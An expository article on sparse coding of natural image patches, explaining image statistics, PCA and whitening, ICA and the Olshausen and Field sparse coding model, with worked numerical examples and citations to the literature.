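# Sparse coding of natural image patches, and PCA and ICA as baselines

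## Image patches, linear codes and the statistics of natural images

Sparse coding describes each item of data, such as a small patch of a photograph, as a sum of a few patterns from a larger stock. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, showed that a computer can learn such a stock from photographs of landscapes. Nearly every pattern it learned was a short edge or stripe, confined to one spot and set at one angle. On the same kind of picture, principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, gives wave-like patterns that spread across the whole patch. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components that carry as little information about one another as possible, gives edges, as sparse coding does. *Linking V1 receptive field properties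 to optimal coding principles* reports the same difference between PCA and ICA on natural image patches.

The result matters to neuroscience because the edge-like patterns resemble the stimuli that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to most strongly. It also matters to people who study artificial neural networks, who now use PCA and ICA as simple baselines for more elaborate methods. Sparse coding, PCA and ICA all build an image by adding patterns together, but they differ in which statistical regularities they can detect. Explaining the result therefore starts with the regularities that photographs contain.

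### Patches, basis functions and filters

A greyscale digital photograph is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. To make a patch, a researcher cuts out a small square, say 16 by 16 pixels, and reads its values row by row into a list of 256 numbers, the vector x. Each patch is then a point in a space with one axis per pixel, and a hundred thousand patches form a cloud of points.

Turning the square into a list x discards its layout, including the fact that pixel 1 touches pixels 2 and 17. If someone scrambled the pixels of every patch in the same way, PCA, ICA and sparse coding would return the same patterns, scrambled in that way. So when a method produces compact edges, the compactness comes from the photographs, because the method has no information about which pixels are neighbours.

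The linear model treats each patch as a weighted sum:

x = As = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

Each column aᵢ of the matrix A is a basis function, a pattern of pixels with the same dimensions as the patch. The number sᵢ is its coefficient, the amount of that pattern in the patch. The basis functions stay fixed while the coefficients change from patch to patch. Coefficients are also called latent variables, because the camera records only x and s has to be inferred from it.

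A filter works in the other direction, using a set of pixel weights w to turn a patch x into a single number, u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. A bank of filters, stacked as the rows of a matrix W, gives a vector of these numbers, u = Wx. If A is square and invertible, W = A⁻¹ recovers the coefficients exactly. Even so, a filter need not look like the basis function whose coefficient it computes.

In a patch of only two pixels, the basis functions might be a₁ = (1, 0), which brightens the first pixel alone, and a₂ = (1, 1), which brightens both. Then x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. Solving for the coefficients gives s₁ = x₁ − x₂ and s₂ = x₂, so the filters are (1, −1) and (0, 1). Each filter uses a different set of pixels from its basis function. For example, a₁ brightens only the first pixel, but its filter takes the difference between the two. For the patch (5, 3), the filters return 2 and 3, and 2(1, 0)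 + 3(1, 1) = (5, 3).

Basis functions and the filters that compute their coefficients are the same when the basis functions are at right angles to each other and have length one, as in PCA. They differ most in an overcomplete model, which has more basis functions than pixels. Such a model has no inverse, so many sets of coefficients fit the same patch and a further rule is needed to choose among them. The distinction affects any comparison with the brain, because a visual neuron's receptive field, the region and pattern of light to which it responds, describes how the cell weights its input, as a filter does. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, cautioned that their learned basis functions are therefore not strictly receptive fields.

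### Correlation and independence

A pixel's brightness varies from patch to patch, so we can treat it as a random variable. Its variance is the average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if neither tendency is stronger. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. For 256 pixels, the variances and covariances form a 256 by 256 table called the covariance matrix.

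The mean and variance completely determine a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. For several variables, the means and the covariance matrix do so. Kurtosis measures how far a distribution departs from the bell shape towards a sharp peak and heavy tails. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3, so that a Gaussian has kurtosis zero. For example, a variable that equals 0 with probability 0.9, and +1 or −1 with probability 0.05 each, has variance 0.1 and average fourth power 0.1, so its kurtosis is 0.1/0.01 − 3 = 7.

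Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is. In bits, it is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so a peaked, heavy-tailed variable is more predictable than a Gaussian one of equal variance.

Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, which means their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, p(z₁, z₂) = p(z₁)p(z₂). Independent variables always have zero covariance, but variables with zero covariance can still be dependent. *Natural Image Statistics*, a textbook by Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009), gives an example in which points are spread evenly over a square standing on one corner, the region where |z₁| + |z₂| < 1. Reversing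 the sign of z₁ leaves this distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of the covariance, so the covariance must be zero. The variables are still dependent, because the value of z₁ limits the range of z₂. When z₁ = 0, z₂ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but when z₁ = 0.75, it must lie between −0.25 and 0.25.

Rotating the square by 45 degrees, so that its sides line up with the axes, makes its two coordinates independent. Covariance can't be used to find this rotation because it is zero both before and after. For jointly Gaussian variables, however, zero covariance does imply independence, so whether covariance is enough for photographs depends on whether photographs are Gaussian.

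### What photographs of nature have in common

Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images. Graham and Field (2009), in *Natural Images*, consider an 8 by 8 patch with 256 grey levels per pixel. If every pattern were equally likely, its entropy would be 8 bits for each of 64 pixels, or 512 bits, which allows about 10¹⁵⁴ different patches. They estimate the entropy of natural patches of this size at roughly 40% of 512 bits. The difference is redundancy, the part of the signal that can be predicted from the rest.

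The most obvious source of redundancy is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, plotted pairs of pixels at three separations and found that the correlation was strong at short range and weakened with distance.

The same regularity can be described in terms of waves. Any image is a sum of sinusoidal gratings, which are regular light and dark stripes with soft edges. Each grating has an orientation, a spatial frequency f (the number of cycles across the image), an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its stripes). Power is the square of the amplitude. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, measured six photographs from England and Greece that contained no buildings, roads or other artificial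 objects. Amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, and power therefore as 1/f². Simoncelli and Olshausen cite many later measurements in which the exponent for power was near 2. Field named grassland and the night sky as exceptions.

When the power spectrum falls as k/f², every octave (doubling of frequency) carries the same power. A ring of radius f in the two-dimensional frequency plane has circumference 2πf, so the power between f₀ and 2f₀ is the integral of 2πf · k/f², which is 2πk ln 2 for any f₀. Equal power per octave is what one would expect if scenes have much the same statistics from near and from far.

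None of this rules out a Gaussian distribution, but the outputs of filters do. A Gabor filter is a grating that fades out under a bell-shaped envelope, so it responds to stripes of one width and tilt in one place. On natural images, most of its outputs are near zero and a few are very large, giving them a positive kurtosis. Simoncelli and Olshausen conclude that the pixels cannot be jointly Gaussian, because every weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, found that no local linear filtering would remove the non-Gaussian character of pictures they took in the woods.

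Dependence also persists between filters. Simoncelli and Olshausen compared two filters that looked at separate parts of an image. The outputs were almost uncorrelated, yet when one was large, whether positive or negative, the other varied more widely. The tilted square's coordinates were also uncorrelated but dependent, but a rotation made them independent, whereas no rotation or other linear step does so for these outputs.

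### Edges and phase

Covariance misses edges because it does not capture how the phases of an image's component waves align. For example, a row of pixels that alternates between dark and light in regular blocks is the sum of the waves sin x, (1/3) sin 3x, (1/5) sin 5x and so on. At x = 0 all of them cross zero going upwards, and together they make the jump from dark to light. If each wave is shifted sideways by a random amount, the amplitudes stay the same, but the upward crossings no longer line up and the sharp step becomes an irregular ripple.

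This change does not affect covariances. If image statistics are the same at every position, the covariance of two pixels depends only on their displacement from each other. The full set of these covariances then determines the power spectrum, and vice versa, and neither depends on phase. A method that uses only covariances therefore cannot distinguish photographs from noise with the same amplitude spectrum, and Olshausen and Field found that the principal components of the two looked identical.

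Like covariance, all other statistics of pixel pairs fail to capture lines. Olshausen and Field took a black and white picture of squiggly lines and recorded how often each combination of values occurred in pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart. An artificial image with matching pair statistics had no lines in it. When they instead matched the statistics of 3 by 3 pixel blocks, the artificial image did show short oriented strokes. A line is a relation among three or more points. Two neighbouring dark pixels make a third one likely further along in the same direction, and pair statistics don't capture this.

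Pairwise correlations make up about 40% of the total redundancy in 8 by 8 natural image patches, according to an estimate by Chandler and Field that Graham and Field quote. The rest, more than half, comes from relations that PCA cannot use.

### Simple cells and the purpose of a visual code

The biological puzzle behind this work dates from 1958, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of the cat. Spots of light, which work well on cells in the eye, did not make the cortical cells fire. *The life of the cortical column* recounts from Hubel's memoir that a cell suddenly fired like a machine gun while they were sliding a glass with a black dot into their instrument. The cell was responding to the faint shadow of the glass's moving edge, not to the dot.

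According to *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor models*, Hubel and Wiesel used the term simple cells for neurons that have separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, sum the light falling on these regions roughly linearly, and balance excitation and inhibition under diffuse light. A simple cell's receptive field is usually described as localised, oriented and bandpass, meaning that it covers one small region, has subregions elongated in one direction, and prefers a limited range of spatial frequencies, typically one to two octaves wide.

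One explanation for why the cortex contains such cells goes back to Horace Barlow, a Cambridge physiologist. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays between sense organ and brain recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. He defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused, and credited the psychologist Fred Attneave with an earlier version of the idea. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, withdrew part of this proposal. Humans have about two million optic nerve fibres but probably a billion neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive their signals, so the brain can hardly be compressing the image at that stage. He now thought that a good code makes hidden redundancy explicit, in a form that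 later stages can recognise at once.

Field had reached a similar position in 1987 by comparing codes on a single measure, the share of an image's variance carried by the most active few per cent of units. The best code depends on the images. For a picture of scattered dots, in which one pixel in a hundred is lit, the pixels themselves are a good code, while a code of gratings needs nearly all its coefficients. For a sum of ten gratings, the grating code is better because it needs only ten of its 65,536 coefficients. Natural images fell in between. Gabor filters packed the most variance into the fewest active units when their bandwidth was about 0.5 to 1.5 octaves, in good agreement with the bandwidths of simple cells.

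Field's codes converted relations among pixels into a distribution of responses in each unit that were mostly near zero and occasionally large. In his view, this did not reduce redundancy, because the codes had as many units as the image had pixels. He called his six images an extremely small sample, and he had tried only two families of filter, so another function might do better.

Field's later paper, *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (1994), extended the measurements to 55 scenes. He now proposed kurtosis as the signature of a sparse code, and found that it peaked at bandwidths matching those of cortical cells. He also contrasted two aims of coding. A compact code, such as PCA produces, describes every image with the same reduced set of units. A sparse distributed code does not reduce the number of units. All of them are equally likely to respond across the whole range of images, but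 only a few respond to any one image.

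## Decorrelation: principal component analysis and whitening

PCA, Field's example of a compact code, uses only the pixel covariance matrix C. After each pixel's mean is subtracted, C is the average of xxᵀ over all patches.

### Finding the directions of greatest variance

A filter w of length one turns each patch into a number, and the variance of that number over all patches is wᵀCw. The first principal component is the w that makes this variance as large as possible. At the maximum, turning w slightly in any direction no longer changes the variance, which requires Cw to point along w:

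Cw = λw

A vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks in this way is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides of Cw = λw by wᵀ gives wᵀCw = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance of the filter's output, and the first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component has the largest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. If the columns of U are the eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix D holds their eigenvalues, then C = UDUᵀ. The outputs Uᵀx have covariance matrix D, whose off-diagonal entries are all zero, so PCA's outputs are uncorrelated.

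Two neighbouring pixels with variance 1 and correlation 0.9 have a covariance matrix C with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (1.9, 1.9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.1, −0.1), so (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the eigenvectors. Scaling them to length one gives two components, the sum (x₁ + x₂)/√2, with variance 1.9, and the difference (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with variance 0.1. The sum carries 95% of the total variance of 2. A patch with pixels 1.2 and 1.0 has components 1.56 and 0.14.

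A simple model of learning in neurons yields the same components, which is one reason vision researchers took an interest in PCA. Under Hebb's rule, a connection grows in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends. Olshausen's teaching handout *Linear Hebbian learning and PCA* shows that the weights of a linear unit then change at the average rate Cw, so they grow along each eigenvector as e^(λt). For the two pixels, the weights grow as e^(1.9t) along the sum and e^(0.1t) along the difference, so by t = 2 they have grown 37 times as much along the sum. Oja's rule adds a decay term that stops the growth when the weights reach length one. Sanger's rule trains each further unit on what remains of the input after subtracting the contributions of the earlier ones, so the units learn the components in order. Sanger proved in 1989 that his rule converges to the eigenvectors with probability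 one.

### Why the components of photographs are waves

The statistics of photographs are roughly the same at every position, a property called stationarity, so the covariance of two pixels depends mainly on the displacement between them. This almost determines the principal components before they are computed.

The argument is simplest for pixels arranged in a ring. Let c(d) be the covariance of two pixels d steps apart, and let a wave have the value cos(ωj) at pixel j. Multiplying the wave by C gives, at pixel i, the sum over d of c(d)cos(ω(i + d)). Since c(d) = c(−d), the sine terms cancel in pairs and leave

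cos(ωi) · Σ c(d)cos(ωd)

This is the original wave times a constant, so every wave that fits the ring is an eigenvector. The constant is its eigenvalue, and it equals the power of the images at that frequency. Suppose each pixel in a ring of four has variance 1, covariance 0.6 with each neighbour and covariance 0.3 with the opposite pixel. The uniform pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 2.5. The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which are the same wave shifted by one pixel, both have eigenvalue 0.7. The fastest alternation, (1, −1, 1, −1), has eigenvalue 0.1.

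Image patches have borders, so the argument holds only approximately, but their components are still close to sine waves that fill the patch. Power in photographs falls steeply with frequency, so ordering the components from highest to lowest variance also orders them from coarse to fine. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, obtained such waves from 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, cut from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar scenes.

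Some early studies found similarities between the principal components of natural images and biological vision. Baddeley and Hancock (1991), in *A statistical analysis of natural images matches psychophysically derived orientation tuning curves*, reported that the first component was a Gaussian blob. The next components were horizontal and vertical patterns resembling the first derivative of a Gaussian (a light region beside a dark one), then higher derivatives. Two components acted as bar detectors, with orientation selectivity similar to estimates from experiments on human vision. Hancock, Baddeley and Smith (1992), in *The principal components of natural images*, again found derivatives of Gaussians and compared them to operators in visual cortex.

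Hancock and colleagues also found that the components of natural images did not depend on image scale, whereas those of printed text depended on it heavily. One text component responded to the gaps between words. The power spectrum explains the difference. If power falls as 1/f², magnifying the image multiplies the power at every frequency by the same factor, which leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. Text has a characteristic size, set by its letters and spaces, so magnification changes which patterns fit the patch.

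Davies and Eglen (2020), in *[Re] The principal components of natural images*, repeated the analysis on the original photographs, using Sanger's rule to learn the first 15 components. According to the notes to their code, *Reproduction of Hancock, P. et al, 1991*, all the main features reappeared. A few later components changed places, as expected given their very similar variances. They had to make a new text image, and in it the component for word gaps moved from seventh place to fifth.

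Any resemblance to cortical receptive fields in the first 15 components does not extend to the rest. Olshausen and Field, also using Sanger's rule, computed all 64 components of 8 by 8 natural image patches. None was localised, and the vast majority resembled no known cortical receptive field. They argued that the first few look oriented only because they consist of a small number of low-frequency waves. Half a cycle of such a wave gives a small patch a light side and a dark side, much like the first derivative of a Gaussian.

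The noise images with random phases support this explanation. They contain no edges, yet their principal components looked identical to those of photographs, so the oriented look of the early components is not evidence that PCA has detected edges.

### Whitening leaves a rotation undetermined

PCA is only one of many ways to decorrelate pixels. To see the others, first divide each principal component by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that every output has variance 1. This is whitening, and in matrix form it gives z = D^(−1/2)Uᵀx, whose covariance matrix is the identity matrix I. Now apply any rotation V, with or without a mirror reflection. The covariance matrix of Vz is VIVᵀ = VVᵀ = I, so the new outputs are still uncorrelated and still have variance 1. Every matrix of the form

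W = V D^(−1/2) Uᵀ

is therefore a whitening matrix. In geometric terms, whitening gives the cloud of patches the same spread in every direction, and turning the cloud does not change its spread.

Every whitening matrix has the form W = QC^(−1/2), where C is the covariance matrix and Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, start from the condition that W whitens the data exactly when WᵀW = C⁻¹. Setting Q = WC^(1/2) then gives QᵀQ = C^(1/2)C⁻¹C^(1/2) = I, so Q is orthogonal. The covariance therefore determines the stretching but leaves Q free. For 16 by 16 patches, W has 65,536 entries. The whitening condition imposes 32,896 constraints, one for each distinct entry of the covariance matrix, which leaves 32,640 free angles of rotation.

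The example of two pixels with correlation 0.9 shows how different the members of this family can be. Each row of the table gives two uncorrelated outputs, each with variance 1.

| Whitening | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.51x₁ + 0.51x₂ | 2.24x₁ − 2.24x₂ |
| Symmetric (ZCA) | 1.94x₁ − 1.22x₂ | −1.22x₁ + 1.94x₂ |
| Cholesky | 2.29x₁ − 2.06x₂ | x₂ |
| PCA outputs turned by 20° | −0.28x₁ + 1.25x₂ | 2.28x₁ − 1.93x₂ |

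Setting V = I gives PCA whitening. Setting V = U rotates the whitened data back towards the original pixel axes and gives the symmetric matrix C^(−1/2). Bell and Sejnowski named this solution ZCA, for zero-phase component analysis. Each ZCA output is one pixel minus part of its neighbour. On their photographs, every ZCA filter had a centre one pixel wide and a surround of opposite sign, and all the filters were copies of one pattern shifted to different pixels. They noted that such filters approximate the responses of ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye, and of the relay cells between the eye and the cortex. The one-pixel centre weakens the comparison. Earlier models obtained wider centres by assuming that the input was noisy, an assumption that Bell and Sejnowski considered questionable.

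Cholesky whitening keeps one pixel unchanged and replaces the other with the part that the first does not predict. The last row of the table is an arbitrary choice, and one can likewise pick V at random for whole patches. Each filter is then a random mixture of all the waves, with weights proportional to 1/√λ. The eigenvalues of photographs fall roughly as 1/f², so these weights rise roughly in proportion to frequency, and the filters look like fine-grained noise spread over the patch.

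Kessy and colleagues proved that each standard whitening method is optimal for some purpose beyond decorrelation. ZCA whitening minimises the total squared distance between the whitened data and the original, and so preserves the spatial layout of the image. PCA whitening concentrates as much as possible of the outputs' covariance with all the pixels into the first few outputs. Decorrelation alone does not distinguish between whitening methods, because filters that look like global waves, centre-surround spots or noise all achieve it perfectly.

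The family also contains localised, oriented filters. A suitable V produces them by adding waves of similar frequency and orientation so that they reinforce one another in one place and cancel elsewhere. The covariances alone do not determine V, so ICA selects one by also requiring independence. Even independence cannot determine V for Gaussian data, because a whitened Gaussian distribution is the same after every rotation.

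One could choose an edge-like V by hand. A rule that turned any covariance matrix into edge filters would also work, but it would return the same filters for noise with the same spectrum as photographs, so the edges would come from the rule and not from the photographs. Edges remain visible after whitening, and Bell and Sejnowski noted that an image is still recognisable after ZCA whitening has flattened its amplitude spectrum.

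### Sparse variants of PCA

Some versions of PCA do produce localised patterns, but they add a requirement of sparseness, meaning that most of the pixel weights or most of the coefficients should be zero or close to it. The result depends on which of the two the requirement applies to.

Shan, Tong and Cottrell (2016), in *A Single Model Explains both Visual and Auditory Precortical Coding*, minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the pixel weights, which are the entries of A, while limiting the average squared value of each coefficient to 1. They reduced patches of 20 by 20 pixels to 100 coefficients. The basis functions became round blobs that tiled the patch, with 96.31% of the weights exactly zero, and the corresponding filters had centres and surrounds. They were localised but had no orientation. The model learned essentially the same blobs when trained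 on pink noise, which has the 1/f amplitude spectrum of natural scenes but no other structure. On white noise, which has no correlations, each basis function shrank to a single pixel.

That result fits the covariance argument. When the penalty is small and there are fewer coefficients than pixels, the reconstruction error depends on the data only through the covariance matrix. This allowed a fast approximation that uses only that matrix and cut the computing time from 37 minutes to 10 seconds. The penalty makes the basis functions compact, but the covariance matrix lacks the information needed to learn edges.

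Chen and Rohe (2021), in *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, obtained edges with a sparse form of PCA. Their method starts with the leading principal components, rotates them to make one matrix as sparse as possible, and shrinks its small entries towards zero. They sampled 12,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from Olshausen and Field's ten photographs, whitened as in the original study, and extracted 49 patterns. Judged by eye, all 49 appeared to be simple lines and edges, unlike the 49 patterns from ordinary PCA.

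Chen and Rohe transposed the data matrix before the analysis, so that patches took the place of pixels and the demand for sparseness fell on the coefficients rather than the pixel weights. They call this use of their method sparse coding. Their rotation maximises the varimax criterion, which here reduces to the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients when the sum of their squares is fixed. Fourth powers are also the main ingredient of kurtosis, so the method chooses its rotation with a statistic that covariance does not contain. Chen and Rohe did not try it on images with random phases, but the coefficients there would predictably be close to Gaussian, and no rotation would make them noticeably sparser than any other.

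### Reconstruction error

Among linear codes that keep only k numbers per patch, the first k principal components rebuild the patch with the smallest mean squared error, equal to the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. In the two-pixel case, keeping only the sum of the pixels leaves an error of 0.1, while keeping only x₁ and estimating x₂ as 0.9x₁ leaves 0.19.

The k components achieve this optimum as a group. Rotating them among themselves gives different patterns that reconstruct every patch equally well, so a low reconstruction error is not evidence that the individual waves are meaningful. This freedom to rotate also explains why sparse variants of PCA can capture almost as much variance. The 100 blobs that Shan and colleagues learned captured 99.23% of the variance that 100 principal components capture. But in simulations by Chen and Rohe with up to 16 components, two earlier sparse methods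 explained less than half as much variance as PCA. Chen and Rohe's own method came closest to PCA, which is the upper limit for all of them.

Squared error is also a poor guide to what matters in a picture. Olshausen and Field pointed out that rebuilding patches from only the first eight of their 64 components would give blurry images. Bell and Sejnowski noted that sharp edges contain many high-frequency waves of low amplitude, which PCA discards first. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, compared PCA with oriented filters by coding efficiency instead.

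In their textbook chapter *Principal Components and Whitening*, Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009) conclude that PCA fails as a model of the visual system but provides the basis for the models that succeed. Researchers often use PCA to prepare the data. Bell and Sejnowski whitened their patches with ZCA before running ICA, which left approximately a rotation to find. Without whitening, they obtained similar filters, but learning took much longer.

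## Sparseness: the Olshausen and Field model

Covariance leaves the rotation of whitened patches undetermined. Olshausen and Field chose a rotation by looking for a code in which only a few coefficients at a time are far from zero. They argued that if a code keeps the information in the image, lowering the entropies of the individual coefficients reduces the dependence between them. This is because the individual entropies add up to at least the joint entropy, with equality only if the coefficients are independent, and keeping the information fixes the joint entropy. Barlow had called a code with this aim a minimum-entropy code. Many distributions have low entropy, and Olshausen and Field chose one with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. They conjectured that this shape suits natural images because a few patterns from a large stock can describe any one image.

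### The cost function

Olshausen and Field turned this aim into a quantity that a computer can minimise:

E = |x − As|² + λ[S(s₁/σ) + S(s₂/σ) + …]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second term adds a penalty S for each coefficient separately. The constant σ sets the scale on which a coefficient counts as large, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, |s|, log(1 + s²) and −exp(−s²), and report qualitatively similar results from all three.

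Comparing two codes with the same sum of squares shows why these penalties lead to sparse codes. The code (1, 0) puts all its activity into one coefficient, while (0.71, 0.71) spreads it over two.

| Penalty | Total for (1, 0) | Total for (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| log(1 + s²) | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| −exp(−s²) | −1.37 | −1.21 |
| Square, for comparison | 1.00 | 1.00 |

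All three penalties are lower for the concentrated code, but the sum of squares is the same for both codes, so a squared penalty would shrink the coefficients without concentrating them.

The slope of each penalty determines what happens to weak coefficients. The absolute value has the same slope at every size, so it takes a fixed amount off each coefficient and sets the weakest to exactly zero. The slope of log(1 + s²) is 2s/(1 + s²), so this penalty pulls a coefficient of 0.1 towards zero about ten times as strongly as a coefficient of 3, relative to their sizes. It leaves weak coefficients close to zero but not exactly zero. George Harpur, who was working on a similar algorithm, pointed out to Olshausen and Field that choosing a penalty also means making an assumption about how often coefficients of each size occur.

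### Inferring the coefficients

The minimisation has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop holds the basis functions fixed and finds the best coefficients for one patch. Each coefficient starts from some value and changes, until E stops falling, at a rate proportional to

bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼsⱼ − (λ/σ)S′(sᵢ/σ)

Here bᵢ = aᵢ·x is the overlap of basis function i with the patch, the sum of their products pixel by pixel. Cᵢⱼ = aᵢ·aⱼ is the overlap between basis functions i and j. The sum over j subtracts the part of bᵢ that the active functions already account for, so the first two terms equal the overlap of aᵢ with the residual, x − As. The last term, which contains the slope S′ of the penalty, pulls the coefficient towards zero.

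A small example makes the effect visible. Take two pixels, three basis functions of length one, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (1, 1)/√2, and the cost

E = ½|x − As|² + 0.1(|s₁| + |s₂| + |s₃|)

*Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) uses a cost of this form. The patch (1, 1) has an overlap of 1.414 with a₃. The penalty reduces this by 0.1, giving the code (0, 0, 1.314). The reconstruction is (0.929, 0.929) and the residual is (0.071, 0.071). Half the squared error is 0.005 and the penalty is 0.131, so the total cost is 0.136.

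The first two basis functions can also describe this patch, with the code (0.9, 0.9, 0). Half the squared error is then 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, for a total of 0.19. Adding some of a₁ to the code with the lower total, which uses only a₃, would not improve it. The overlap of a₁ with that code's residual is 0.071, so a small coefficient on a₁ would lower the error term by 0.071 per unit but raise the penalty by 0.1 per unit.

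Iterative thresholding, a common procedure, reaches this answer in small steps. Each step moves every coefficient by a fraction of its basis function's overlap with the residual, then pulls it a fixed amount towards zero. If the fraction is one half, the fixed amount is 0.05. Starting from zero, the first step gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.657). After that, a₁ and a₂ lose 0.007 at each step while a₃ gains 0.010, because the third basis function overlaps more with what remains of the patch. The first two coefficients reach zero after about sixty more steps.

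The table gives the codes of four patches beside the overlaps that linear filters would compute.

| Patch | Overlaps with a₁, a₂, a₃ | Code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0.707 | (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.095 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0.707 | (0, 0.9, 0) | 0.095 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1.414 | (0, 0, 1.314) | 0.136 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1, 0.5, 1.061 | (0.441, 0, 0.649) | 0.115 |

Inference is nonlinear. The patches (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (1, 1), but the sum of their codes, (0.9, 0.9, 0), is not the code of (1, 1). Reconstruction remains linear, since adding two codes always adds their reconstructions. No fixed filter can compute the first coefficient, because a₁ has an overlap of 1 with three of the four patches, while the coefficient is 0.9 for one, 0 for another and 0.441 for the third.

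### Learning the basis functions

The outer loop changes the basis functions. After inferring coefficients for a batch of patches, it adds to each basis function a small multiple of

⟨(x − As)sᵢ⟩

where the angle brackets denote the average over the batch. Each basis function moves towards the residuals that remain when its own coefficient is large. With the three functions above, the patch (1, 0.04) has the code (0.9, 0, 0), because the penalty outweighs any use of a₂ or a₃. The residual is (0.1, 0.04), so the update tilts a₁ slightly towards the second pixel. If patches like (1, −0.04) are equally common, the tilts cancel and a₁ keeps its direction.

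Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, explains how the two loops work together. The penalty removes weakly active coefficients, and the basis functions then adapt to the resulting error, so that losing the weak coefficients causes as little error as possible. He notes that Harpur and Prager independently developed a virtually identical algorithm.

The update is a Hebbian rule, like those of Oja and Sanger, but with the residual in place of the input. If λ were zero and there were fewer basis functions than pixels, the rule would learn only some mixture of the leading principal components. The sparseness penalty determines which mixture it learns.

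Without a further constraint, the model can lower the cost simply by lengthening the basis functions. For the patch (1, 1), the residual lies along a₃, so the update makes a₃ longer without turning it. If a₃ were twice as long, a coefficient about half as large would give nearly the same reconstruction, and the cost would fall from 0.136 to 0.069. At ten times the length, the cost would be 0.014. The pattern a₃ represents stays the same, and only the scale of its coefficient changes. The basis functions would therefore grow without bound, and the penalty would become negligible.

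Olshausen and Field kept the basis functions from growing without limit by adjusting the length of each one during training so that all coefficients had the same variance. This also spread activity equally among the units across many images, as in Field's sparse distributed code. Olshausen called such normalisation rather ad hoc. Mairal and colleagues instead cap the length of each basis function at one, which is now common practice.

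Learning is not guaranteed to find the lowest possible cost. Mairal and colleagues explain that, with the absolute-value penalty, the problem is convex when either the coefficients or the basis functions are fixed, but not when both can vary. In a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global minimum. Bristow and Lucey (2014) studied a closely related model in *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* and report that repeated runs reach solutions of comparable quality, although the basis functions differ somewhat from run to run.

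Inference takes up most of the computing time, since it requires an optimisation for every patch. Earlier algorithms also went through the whole training set before each update of the basis functions. Mairal and colleagues instead update them after every patch or small batch. Their method keeps two running sums, of ssᵀ and xsᵀ, which contain everything about past patches that the next update needs. They proved that the method converges to a point where no small change in the basis functions lowers the cost. They also learned basis functions from a single 12-megapixel photograph and used them to fill in missing parts of it.

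### The 1996 experiments

Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images whose components they knew. In the first set, each pixel was active independently, with an exponential distribution that made large values rare. The second set used gratings instead of pixels, and the third used sparse sums of non-orthogonal Gabor patterns. Starting from random basis functions, the algorithm recovered the true components in all three cases.

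PCA would have failed at least two of these tests. Independent pixels with equal variance have a covariance matrix proportional to the identity, so every direction is an eigenvector and PCA does not single out individual pixels. It cannot return the Gabor patterns either, because principal components are always orthogonal and the Gabor patterns are not.

The photographs were ten pictures of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Before cutting patches, Olshausen and Field passed each picture through a filter that multiplied the amplitude at spatial frequency f by

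R(f) = f · exp(−(f/f₀)⁴), with f₀ = 200 cycles per picture

The factor f whitens the picture by cancelling the 1/f fall in amplitude. Without it, a grating at 10 cycles per picture would have about a hundred times the power of one at 100 cycles. The squared error would then depend mostly on broad areas of light and dark, and the algorithm could fail to represent fine detail with little increase in error.

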